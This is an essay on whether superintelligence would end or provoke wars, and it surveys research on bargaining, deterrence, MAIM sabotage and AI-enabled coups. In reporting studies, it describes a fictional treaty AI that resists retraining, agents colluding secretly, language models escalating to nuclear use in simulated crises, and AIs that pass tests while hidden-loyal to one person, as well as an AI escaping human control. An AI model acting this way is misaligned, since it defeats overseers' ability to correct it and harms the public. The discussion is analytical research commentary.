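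The argument about a drive to dominate applies mainly to an AI outside human control, so it matters less for human conflict than it seems to. If rival groups each have their own AI, or one group controls the strongest, an AI with no more ambition than an orangutan can still serve ambitious people.

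## Would superintelligence remove the reasons people fight?

Superintelligence could give people less to fight over, or better ways to settle the disputes that remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions several ways this could happen. Economic growth might largely end scarcity as a source of conflict, AI might help to monitor arms treaties and correct leaders' misjudgements, and countries might become able to bind themselves to agreements. An AI might also enforce the peace, or AI agents might bargain on everyone's behalf. These proposals address different causes of war, so some could work even if others failed.

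### Abundance

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. When two sides divide a fixed stock, one can gain only what the other loses. Drexler argues that the prospect of a vastly larger stock gives everyone less reason to fight over shares. In a 2024 essay with the same title, he accepts that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict.

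In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar argument about a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. A small share of an enormous total could be worth more to a group than what it could expect from trying to win everything. But they warn that the gains might go to only a few people.

Suppose two groups each have 0.5 units of wealth, and cooperation would make both a thousand times richer, bringing each to 500. A group that fought and took everything would have 1,000. Going from 0.5 to 500 is about ten doublings, and going from 500 to 1,000 is only one more. If each doubling is worth about the same to people, and a failed attempt would leave the group at 0.5, fighting makes sense only when the chance of failure is below about one in eleven.

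This works because fighting puts the growth at risk. The argument is much weaker if everyone will be a thousand times richer whatever happens. In the bargaining model, multiplying every pot by a thousand doesn't change whether people fight, because war still destroys the same fraction and the same splits are acceptable. The declining power that preferred a war worth 4.4 to a peace worth 3.8 now prefers a war worth 4,400 to a peace worth 3,800. Measuring wealth in doublings doesn't change this, since the growth adds the same ten doublings to every outcome. So abundance gives people a strong reason to cooperate while they are trying to reach it, but a weaker one afterwards, unless they become so rich that more wealth no longer matters to them.

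Civil wars are much more common in poor countries. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin estimated the chance that a civil war would start within ten years. It was about 18% for a country poorer than 90% of the others, 11% for a country with the median income, and 1% for a country richer than 90% of the others. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler suggest that poor people give up less when they join a rebellion. Fearon and Laitin think income mainly reflects the strength of the state, since richer governments have better police and more roads into the countryside. If they are right, making people rich would not bring peace to a country whose government stayed weak.

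Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol's *Poverty and Civil War* (2010) found that the link between poverty and civil war disappears once the analysis accounts for lasting differences between countries. Something in a country's history may have made it both poor and violent.

The effect of wealth on fighting also depends on where the wealth comes from. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) found that in Colombia, violence rose more in coffee-growing districts when the price of coffee fell, and more in oil-producing districts when the price of oil rose. Coffee needs many workers, so a good price raises wages and makes joining an armed group less attractive, whereas oil needs few workers, so a good price mostly means there is more to steal. An economy in which AI does the work would resemble oil more than coffee, and its growth could make fighting more tempting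 unless ordinary people received an income that they would lose by fighting.

### What growth cannot multiply

Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance* denies, in its subtitle, that AI can end scarcity. At least one kind of scarcity looks permanent, that of what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, which people value for their rank or exclusiveness. Only one person can be the most admired musician in a town, and only one family can own the house with the best view. In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Hypothetical choices prove little about behaviour, but rivalry over rank is common. Most of it is peaceful, as in sport, so the competition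 that positional goods guarantee need not lead to war.

Disputes over land are more dangerous. Suppose two groups, North and South, claim the same city as their capital, and AI makes everyone a hundred times richer. Before the boom, South would have given up its claim for a payment of 80, but North could afford only 50. Now North can afford 5,000. If South still asks for 80, North can pay it and end the dispute.

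But South's price will probably rise, because a sum that would once have rebuilt its housing would now make no noticeable difference. If the price rises in proportion to wealth, South will ask for 8,000, and the two sides will be as far apart as before. Both armies will also have a hundred times the money, so neither will have gained an advantage. Growth would still settle some of the grievances around the city, though not the question of whose city it is. Refugees could have good homes wherever they lived, and neither group would need the city for jobs or water.

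Offering more money can even make things worse. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something such as land or the right of return. Among people who held that thing sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. They reacted better if the other side also gave up something it held sacred. These were survey answers, and leaders under pressure may act differently. But if the finding holds, a very rich North would do better to offer an apology or recognition than more money.

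Northern Ireland shows that a rich country can have such a conflict. Britain was among the world's wealthier states throughout the Troubles, which killed more than 3,500 people between the late 1960s and 1998. The 1998 agreement let people in Northern Ireland identify as British, Irish or both, and required the two communities to share power. This made their claims less mutually exclusive, which economic growth alone would not have done. Some disagreements are harder to soften in this way. If one group wants religious law for everyone and another wants it for nobody, each objects to how the other lives, even when both have everything they need.

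### Forecasting wars and checking treaties

If a superintelligence could predict the result of a war and people believed its predictions, it would remove disagreement about who would win, one of the two main reasons bargaining fails.

However, Hammond and colleagues argue that better AI may not solve this problem by default, because bargainers hide information when doing so benefits them. A smarter AI working for one side may just be better at hiding it.

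A neutral AI might be able to prove that it had erased both sides' war plans after reading them, which no human mediator can do. Each government could load its plans into a sealed system that both had inspected, and the system would release only a probability of victory or a proposed settlement. In 1904 Japan could not convince Russia of its strength without revealing its plan of attack. A system like this could have shown Russia the odds while keeping the plan secret.

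The same idea could help with arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal enough to help an attacker. An AI inspector could look at everything and report only whether the country was keeping to the treaty.

Reliable checking might also lead countries to reveal information voluntarily. Suppose military strength runs from 1 to 10 and an AI can certify any country's number. A country at 10 will ask for a certificate, since it gains from being believed. Rivals will then assume that a country without one is at 9 or below, so a country at 9 will want a certificate too, and so on down the scale until only the weakest has nothing to gain by coming forward. Hammond and colleagues call this an unravelling argument. It fails when disclosure itself does harm, as it would have for Japan. They describe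 work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on ways to reveal a secret only if doing so will not leave its owner worse off.

Even then, an AI could not easily measure how much suffering a government is willing to bear, which may depend on a few leaders who don't know the answer themselves. The governments would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system or fed it false plans. AI also adds uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count, and that one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised it.

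### Binding promises

The other main failure is that a side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. In the earlier example of a power shift, A attacked because it could not trust B to keep splitting the pots equally once B was strong. A could accept the deal if B gave an AI control of its new weapons, with an instruction to disable them if B took more than half, and if B could never change that instruction.

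AI has some advantages as a guarantor. Hammond and colleagues note that another party could, in theory, read an AI's code before relying on it, or run the code on many test cases to see what it does. They add that nobody has yet put this kind of mutual inspection to practical use. Today's large models are especially hard to read because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than rules written by a programmer.

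A reader's comment on the essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* refers to a fictional scenario that presents an extreme version of this idea. An American and a Chinese superintelligence agree on a treaty, and the two governments then build a joint AI to enforce it. The joint AI puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later orders, even if someone tries to retrain it. This would solve the commitment problem between the two governments, but they could no longer correct a mistake.

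Hammond and colleagues give two military examples of that danger. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer act. It made the threat of retaliation believable, but once triggered it would have left little chance of calling off the attack. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to overrule it and decided to trust it.

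Devices that make promises binding can also make threats binding. In the earlier bargaining example, both sides preferred any split that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If A can irrevocably instruct an AI to attack unless A gets 0.59, B's best reply is to accept 0.41. Knowing this, B will want to give its own AI the same instruction first. If both do so at once, they have demanded a total of 1.18 when only 1 is available, and their AIs go to war although neither side wanted to. Whether binding commitments make peace more likely therefore depends on which commitments people can make. A technology that could bind governments only to terms that both had signed would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to build one that excludes threats.

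### A common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), written in the wake of the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, distrust, and the desire for reputation, which he called glory. He thought people were equal enough that the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. So nobody is safe, and even someone content with what he has may find it wise to strike first. Promises don't help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes proposed that everyone accept a single ruler strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace. People under such a ruler may want the same things as before, but they no longer need to attack out of fear.

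Modern civil wars fit Hobbes's point about promises. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter reported that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. States can go home with their armies after a war, but settling a civil war requires somebody to disarm and trust the enemy. Walter found that negotiations nearly always succeeded once an outside power promised to enforce the agreement. Outside powers may choose to guarantee the deals that were most likely to last anyway, which would exaggerate the effect.

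The long decline of murder in Europe is the usual evidence for his larger claim. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates from court and coroners' records. In England, killings fell from about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 1 in the twentieth. Other parts of western Europe mostly began at higher rates and also ended near 1. Many medieval killings came from fights between men over insults and honour. Over the same centuries, kings took control of justice and put down private armies.

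The sociologist Norbert Elias had offered an explanation in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). As rulers gained a monopoly of force, nobles had to compete at court instead of on the battlefield, and those who could control their tempers did better. Their manners then spread to other classes. Eisner thinks that the growth of states cannot fully explain the decline. Homicide fell early in the Dutch Republic, where central government was weak, and stayed high for much longer in Italy, where several states had developed courts and officials early. Literacy, religious change and a declining concern with honour may all have contributed. The historian Randolph Roth argues in *American Homicide* (2009) that murder falls when people regard their government as legitimate and rises when they stop. Better medicine explains little of the early decline, because surgeons could not yet save many people with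 serious wounds. The exact rates are uncertain because medieval population figures are rough, but few historians doubt that homicide fell substantially.

If Roth is right, an AI that people regarded as a foreign occupier would not affect their behaviour as a state they accepted would, even if the AI could stop every assault. It might not need to, since it could prevent violence by force alone.

States stopped their subjects from feuding but fought each other with ever larger armies. Hobbes noticed this and compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Putting a common power over part of the world moved the fighting to the borders between powers. A single AI enforcer for the whole world would have no such borders, but two enforcers that each protected half of it would recreate the problem.

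### Would enforcement end conflict or suppress it?

History has examples both of peace that depends on enforcement and of peace that lasts because people no longer want to fight. Communist Yugoslavia kept its national groups at peace for more than four decades, but war began as the federation broke up in 1991. The descendants of feuding English nobles, by contrast, no longer want to feud. In England, lawsuits in the royal courts multiplied between about 1560 and 1640, when homicide was well below its medieval level. People still quarrelled, but they increasingly hired lawyers. Lawsuits are still conflict by the definition used here, but they are clearly an improvement on violence.

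An AI enforcer would probably suppress violence first and might later end some of the hostility. Distrust should fade fastest, because nobody would have to fear a surprise attack. People would still compete for land and rank through courts, elections and lobbying. Hatred might fade over generations without bloodshed, or it might build up while people were unable to act on it. We can't tell which from the history of states, because every state has had to rely on human soldiers and police who could refuse orders. An enforcer that never tired and could not be overthrown would need people's consent less than any earlier government did.

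That makes the choice of its rules very important. John Locke mocked the idea that people would seek protection from polecats and foxes by letting lions devour them. He was writing about absolute kings, but the objection applies to any protector that nobody can restrain. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* calls it "unilateral imposition" when someone gains the power to shape the future regardless of what everyone else wants. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with superintelligence could replace the present disorder among states with a hierarchy, and that the AI itself might end up at the top if it escaped human control.

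Even the most modest rule would favour somebody. Suppose the AI only prevented people from using force. If North held the disputed city on the day the system started, North would keep it until South could persuade it to leave. South would call this a victory for North, and both would have had a reason to seize the city the day before. A court that could hear South's claim would be fairer, but someone would have to decide whether a good claim rests on history, present population or a vote, and who may vote. North and South were already fighting about these questions. The AI could stop them from killing each other over the answers, but no answer would be neutral.

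### Leaving disputes to AI agents

People may hand many disputes to AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf. This looks promising for small disputes. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) examines the fight over whether AI companies must pay to train on books, music and news. By April 2026 there were around 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies, but individual writers and musicians can rarely afford to negotiate one. An agent could do it for them cheaply. Jurcys and Fenwick also expect such agents to bring new problems, including conflict between agents and secret cooperation at the expense of others.

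Hammond and colleagues also argue that AI could help resolve disputes, since it could search through far more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements and act as a mediator. But the selfish motives behind a dispute also encourage each party to use AI to gain an advantage. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which does what its user wants but leaves everyone else worse off. They compare advanced AI systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

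Agents based on current models do not reliably preserve shared resources. Piatti and colleagues (2024, cited in Hammond and colleagues) tested 15 language models on fishing in a shared lake, grazing on common land and limiting pollution. In each case, an agent gained by taking more, but taking too much together destroyed the resource. Even the best models preserved the resource in only 54% of cases.

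An even simpler game shows how much depends on the situation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. An attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, and worst if it did nothing while the other attacked, but both did better under peace than if both attacked. Each of four models played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320 games.

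| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents, exactly ten rounds | 100% |

Agents that knew the game would last ten rounds had no reason to hold back from attacking in the tenth. Expecting an attack then, they had no reason to hold back in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Non-binding messages still made attacks less common. Chupilkin doesn't claim that states would behave in the same way, but the result suggests that it matters whether AI agents can talk and have an open-ended relationship to protect, as well as whether the chosen model is peaceful.

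### Simulated nuclear crises

In the most widely reported test of AI in a crisis, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move and announced an intention, which could be a lie. Each then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both moved at the same time. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all.

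At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

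The models behaved differently from one another, and their behavior depended on the situation. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost every one that it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. Payne suggests that training gave it a preference for restraint that it could abandon when it faced certain defeat.

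The rules of Payne's game pushed the models towards escalation, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. Both sides lost if they both chose all-out war, but otherwise one side's gain was the other's loss. Apart from avoiding that shared defeat, no settlement could leave both better off than fighting, so the game can't show whether AI agents would find a peaceful deal when one existed.

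A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to another rule. Once a model took a nuclear action, the program sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one, never a milder one, to represent accidents. Such accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Payne reports this, but some headlines left it out. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all his findings.

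League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result from Payne's in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their game, two nuclear-armed nations had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goal or the freedom to write moves explains the difference from Payne's results. According to RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use in another set of AI simulations was usually limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

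In larger tests, models recommend nuclear options less often, but their answers are inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries and wordings. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these recommendations were for threats. When models were asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

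Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a dispute between two invented countries and varied only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

We can learn very little about superintelligence from any of this. The models were role-playing with nothing at stake, and they had learned from human writing that includes decades of Cold War strategy. A system whose advice on nuclear war changes with the language of the question has no settled view to project onto its successors. Newer models have already replaced the ones Payne tested. A superintelligence might see at once that a crisis had a solution both sides would prefer, or it might be far better at winning.

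League and Dawson's players turned to nuclear weapons after receiving an order to win. The effect of such an order probably carries over to superintelligence, because it has more to do with people than machines. If North and South both tell their agents to get the whole city, the orders conflict however intelligent the agents are.

Agents might also cooperate because they are alike. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument for this when two agents run on copies of the same model. Each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so it can expect peace only if it holds back. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and a government that wanted to win might replace an agent that followed it.

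People would also have to accept whatever the agents agreed. The Northern Ireland agreement went to a referendum, and 71% of voters there approved it. Two superintelligent agents might draft a better agreement for North and South in a few seconds, but residents who thought their agent had betrayed them could still reject it.

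## Would the race to build and control superintelligence start wars?

An AI could enforce peace or settle disputes only after somebody has built it, and others might go to war to stop them from building it. A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage from superintelligence has the usual motive for preventive war, because the rival could later break any promise it makes now.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or both countries might neglect safety in their hurry and lose control of the AI.

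### When a preventive war would make sense

Powell's condition for preventive war helps explain why two nuclear powers have rarely been tempted to start one. If a nuclear war would destroy nine tenths of the pot, the drop in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by the tenth that survives, would have to exceed 0.9. Even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat gives only 0.1. The declining side can wait, because its rival would also lose nine tenths by attacking later and should concede a lot to avoid that.

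If superintelligence would let the rival attack later without any losses, the rival would then have no reason to concede anything. The most a country could get from peace is the whole of today's pot and nothing afterwards. War today, at even odds, is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of each pot. That is very little, but it beats peace if more than 20 pots are at stake. In this model, the size of a country's lead in AI matters less than whether the lead takes away the other side's ability to hit back.

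Speed also matters, since a gradual shift gives both sides time to adjust their deal. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and open lines of communication, whereas the situation in AI could change within weeks or months. He also describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before any leader understands what is happening. The bargaining model doesn't cover such a war because nobody would have decided to start it.

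*AI and the Probability of Conflict* is more hopeful. It borrows Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that when countries compete on the quality of their weapons rather than the quantity, the next breakthrough can always reverse the ranking, so no country has to fear a rival's permanent lead. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, the first breakthrough might create a permanent lead.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

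Fearon doubts that AI would take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. Growing enormously rich through AI would make a country better at fighting a conventional war, but it wouldn't help much in a nuclear crisis.

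To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. To destroy them, it would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The enemy could add decoys, move its missile submarines into lakes or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. It could also choose its moves by tossing a coin in private, which even a superintelligent AI couldn't predict without information about the coin. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control generals' minds.

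Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because we can't conceive of it. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. That is a reasonable objection to confidence about the distant future. I find Fearon's argument persuasive for the first few years, because even a brilliant plan for a first strike needs factories, sensors and missiles. But countermeasures take time to build too, and a country that suddenly fell behind might be exposed in the meantime. Fearon himself thinks that a partial improvement in one side's chances could make both sides quicker to fire in a severe crisis.

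His argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could help an attacker take territory from countries without them, though he guesses that it would help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can target them. If Fearon is wrong about deterrence, AI could make one state unrivalled in its ability to threaten and dominate the rest, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

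### How likely is a preventive attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the race would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

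They don't think these reasons settle the matter. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than let its rival gain what American leaders saw as a major advantage. A government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Their first reason for doubt is already weakening. They quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this is unlikely to see a rival's data centres as harmless.

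In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states would go to war to gain the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. A RAND paper on the same question, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

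The country without AGI has more to fear, but the country that has it knows that the technology works and may hope to win a war with fewer losses. The United States was in a similar position when it alone had the atomic bomb. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann was among those who favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. American leaders decided against it. Their restraint is encouraging, but one case is weak evidence of what leaders would do next time.

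Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter as much as the technology. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND work that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe AI will become powerful. People who explain to leaders how powerful it may become could therefore be adding to the danger, which Clark sees as a dilemma. Keeping leaders ignorant is also risky, because a leader who first understood the stakes during a crisis would have very little time to think.

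It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has even let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. But if Chinese leaders come to believe the Americans are racing, they may feel they have to race too.

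### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the temptation to strike first could help keep the peace if governments targeted computers. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Expecting sabotage would deter each country from trying.

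Such projects are vulnerable at present. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the largest data centres give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground, and that security at most AI companies is lax. They most want to deter projects in which AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human involvement.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals sabotage it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing country would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. They add that if it ignored milder attacks, its rivals would know how aggressive it was and could justify stronger steps. I think they concede quite a lot here. Sabotage can delay a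 determined rival, but deterring one requires the threat of something worse, which between the United States and China means war.

Other critics question whether governments would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that AI systems could go from designing their successors to superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this transition at months to years. Jason Ross Arnold worries that governments can't see each other's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could lead to mistaken attacks, but say the race creates that danger with or without MAIM. They are right that spies and hackers will target AI projects whatever anyone proposes. But they also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and a frightened government could use that argument to justify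 a strike based on poor information.

They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't reassuring. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, and the two countries were at war within six months of the essay's publication.

Some analysts would rather avoid such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make itself harder to hurt, whoever is ahead in the race. Brundage thinks threats are safer when they enforce standards countries have already agreed on, because each side then knows what would provoke an attack.

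### Can the leader promise restraint?

A country about to win the race could try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use its power to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and describes two main difficulties. Penalties for breaking its promise may look large today but seem trivial once superintelligence has made the country far richer and stronger. And a government that means well now may change its mind, or lose office, before the promise matters.

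One approach is to show good faith by giving up something valuable. This usually works because the insincere won't make the same sacrifice, but here they would. Suppose, in an example based on their model, that the United States would lose 30 from a preventive war. A restrained government would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive government that expects to gain 100 from dominating its rival would give up as much as 130, because avoiding the war saves it 30 and gives it a chance at the 100. The rival therefore can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government it faces.

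A penalty that applies only if the promise is broken works better, but it must be at least as large as the gain of 100. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which Patell and Guest doubt would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to do so.

They therefore consider some stranger arrangements:

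- **Escrow.** The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If it attacks a rival, the host destroys them.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that shut down if they cross into another country's airspace.
- **Automatic degradation.** A device cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike.

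Each of these arrangements needs technology that doesn't exist or that rivals can't yet check. The United States might fool its own weapons into detecting an attack, or an enemy might trick the device into cutting the power. The United States could also secretly build new systems without the restrictions. Patell and Guest think any American government would be very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

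As milder measures, AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. These would not reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and hostility.

Real rivals are less certain than that, and Patell and Guest think restraint could work under such uncertainty. Suppose China rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 30, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30%. It sees a 60% chance that such dominance is technically possible, an 80% chance that the United States would achieve it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives 38%, so China attacks. If American promises reduce the last figure to 60%, the total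 falls to 29% and China waits. The promises don't have to be fully convincing, and they don't have to last forever if China expects to catch up.

However, governments might make only the weak promises. These could be enough while superintelligence remains uncertain, but they would lose much of their value if one country were visibly about to build it.

### Wars outside the great powers

Most wars don't involve two great powers fighting each other. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that AI researchers have neglected these wars. It tests whether they make a great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from losing control of AI.

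They estimate the first by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that diplomacy fails. To use invented numbers, if great powers take opposing sides in a tenth of smaller wars, pressure builds in half of those, and diplomacy fails 5% of the time, then one smaller war in 400 leads to a great-power war. If AI raises the failure rate to 10% through faster weapons and fake videos, it becomes one in 200. No Cold War proxy conflict ended in a direct great-power war, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, and which relied on leaders having hours to decide.

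On terrorism, they argue that people learn things in war zones that they couldn't get from a chatbot, such as how to use drones while an enemy is trying to stop them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. So far, human skill has spread rather than AI. The third hypothesis, the most speculative, is that a government losing a war might deploy an AI it hasn't tested properly, or let AI take over the work of officials it no longer has.

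Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the first two hypotheses and that the third needs more work. They judge whether each risk rises, but not by how much, and their whole argument depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining capable AI. They have therefore shown that these wars deserve more study, but not that they are at least a tenth as important a source of catastrophic risk as great-power conflict, which is the possibility they set out to assess.

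AI is already used in war. In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, an AI-enabled system called Maven, made by the American company Palantir, reportedly helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. AI's role is disputed, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

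We can't yet say how much of the blame for the Minab strike belongs to the software, its data or the people who approved the target. But governments chose this war, and AI let them fight it faster.

### Seizing power at home

The struggle for superintelligence could also happen within a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that the head of an AI company, a head of state or military officers could use AI to take over a government.

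Coup plotters have always needed others to go along with them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders of elite units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose drones, robots and office staff were all AI systems loyal to him alone would not face that problem. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that an AI could appear to serve the whole government and pass its tests while secretly being loyal to one person. They recommend checking systems for hidden loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most powerful AI.

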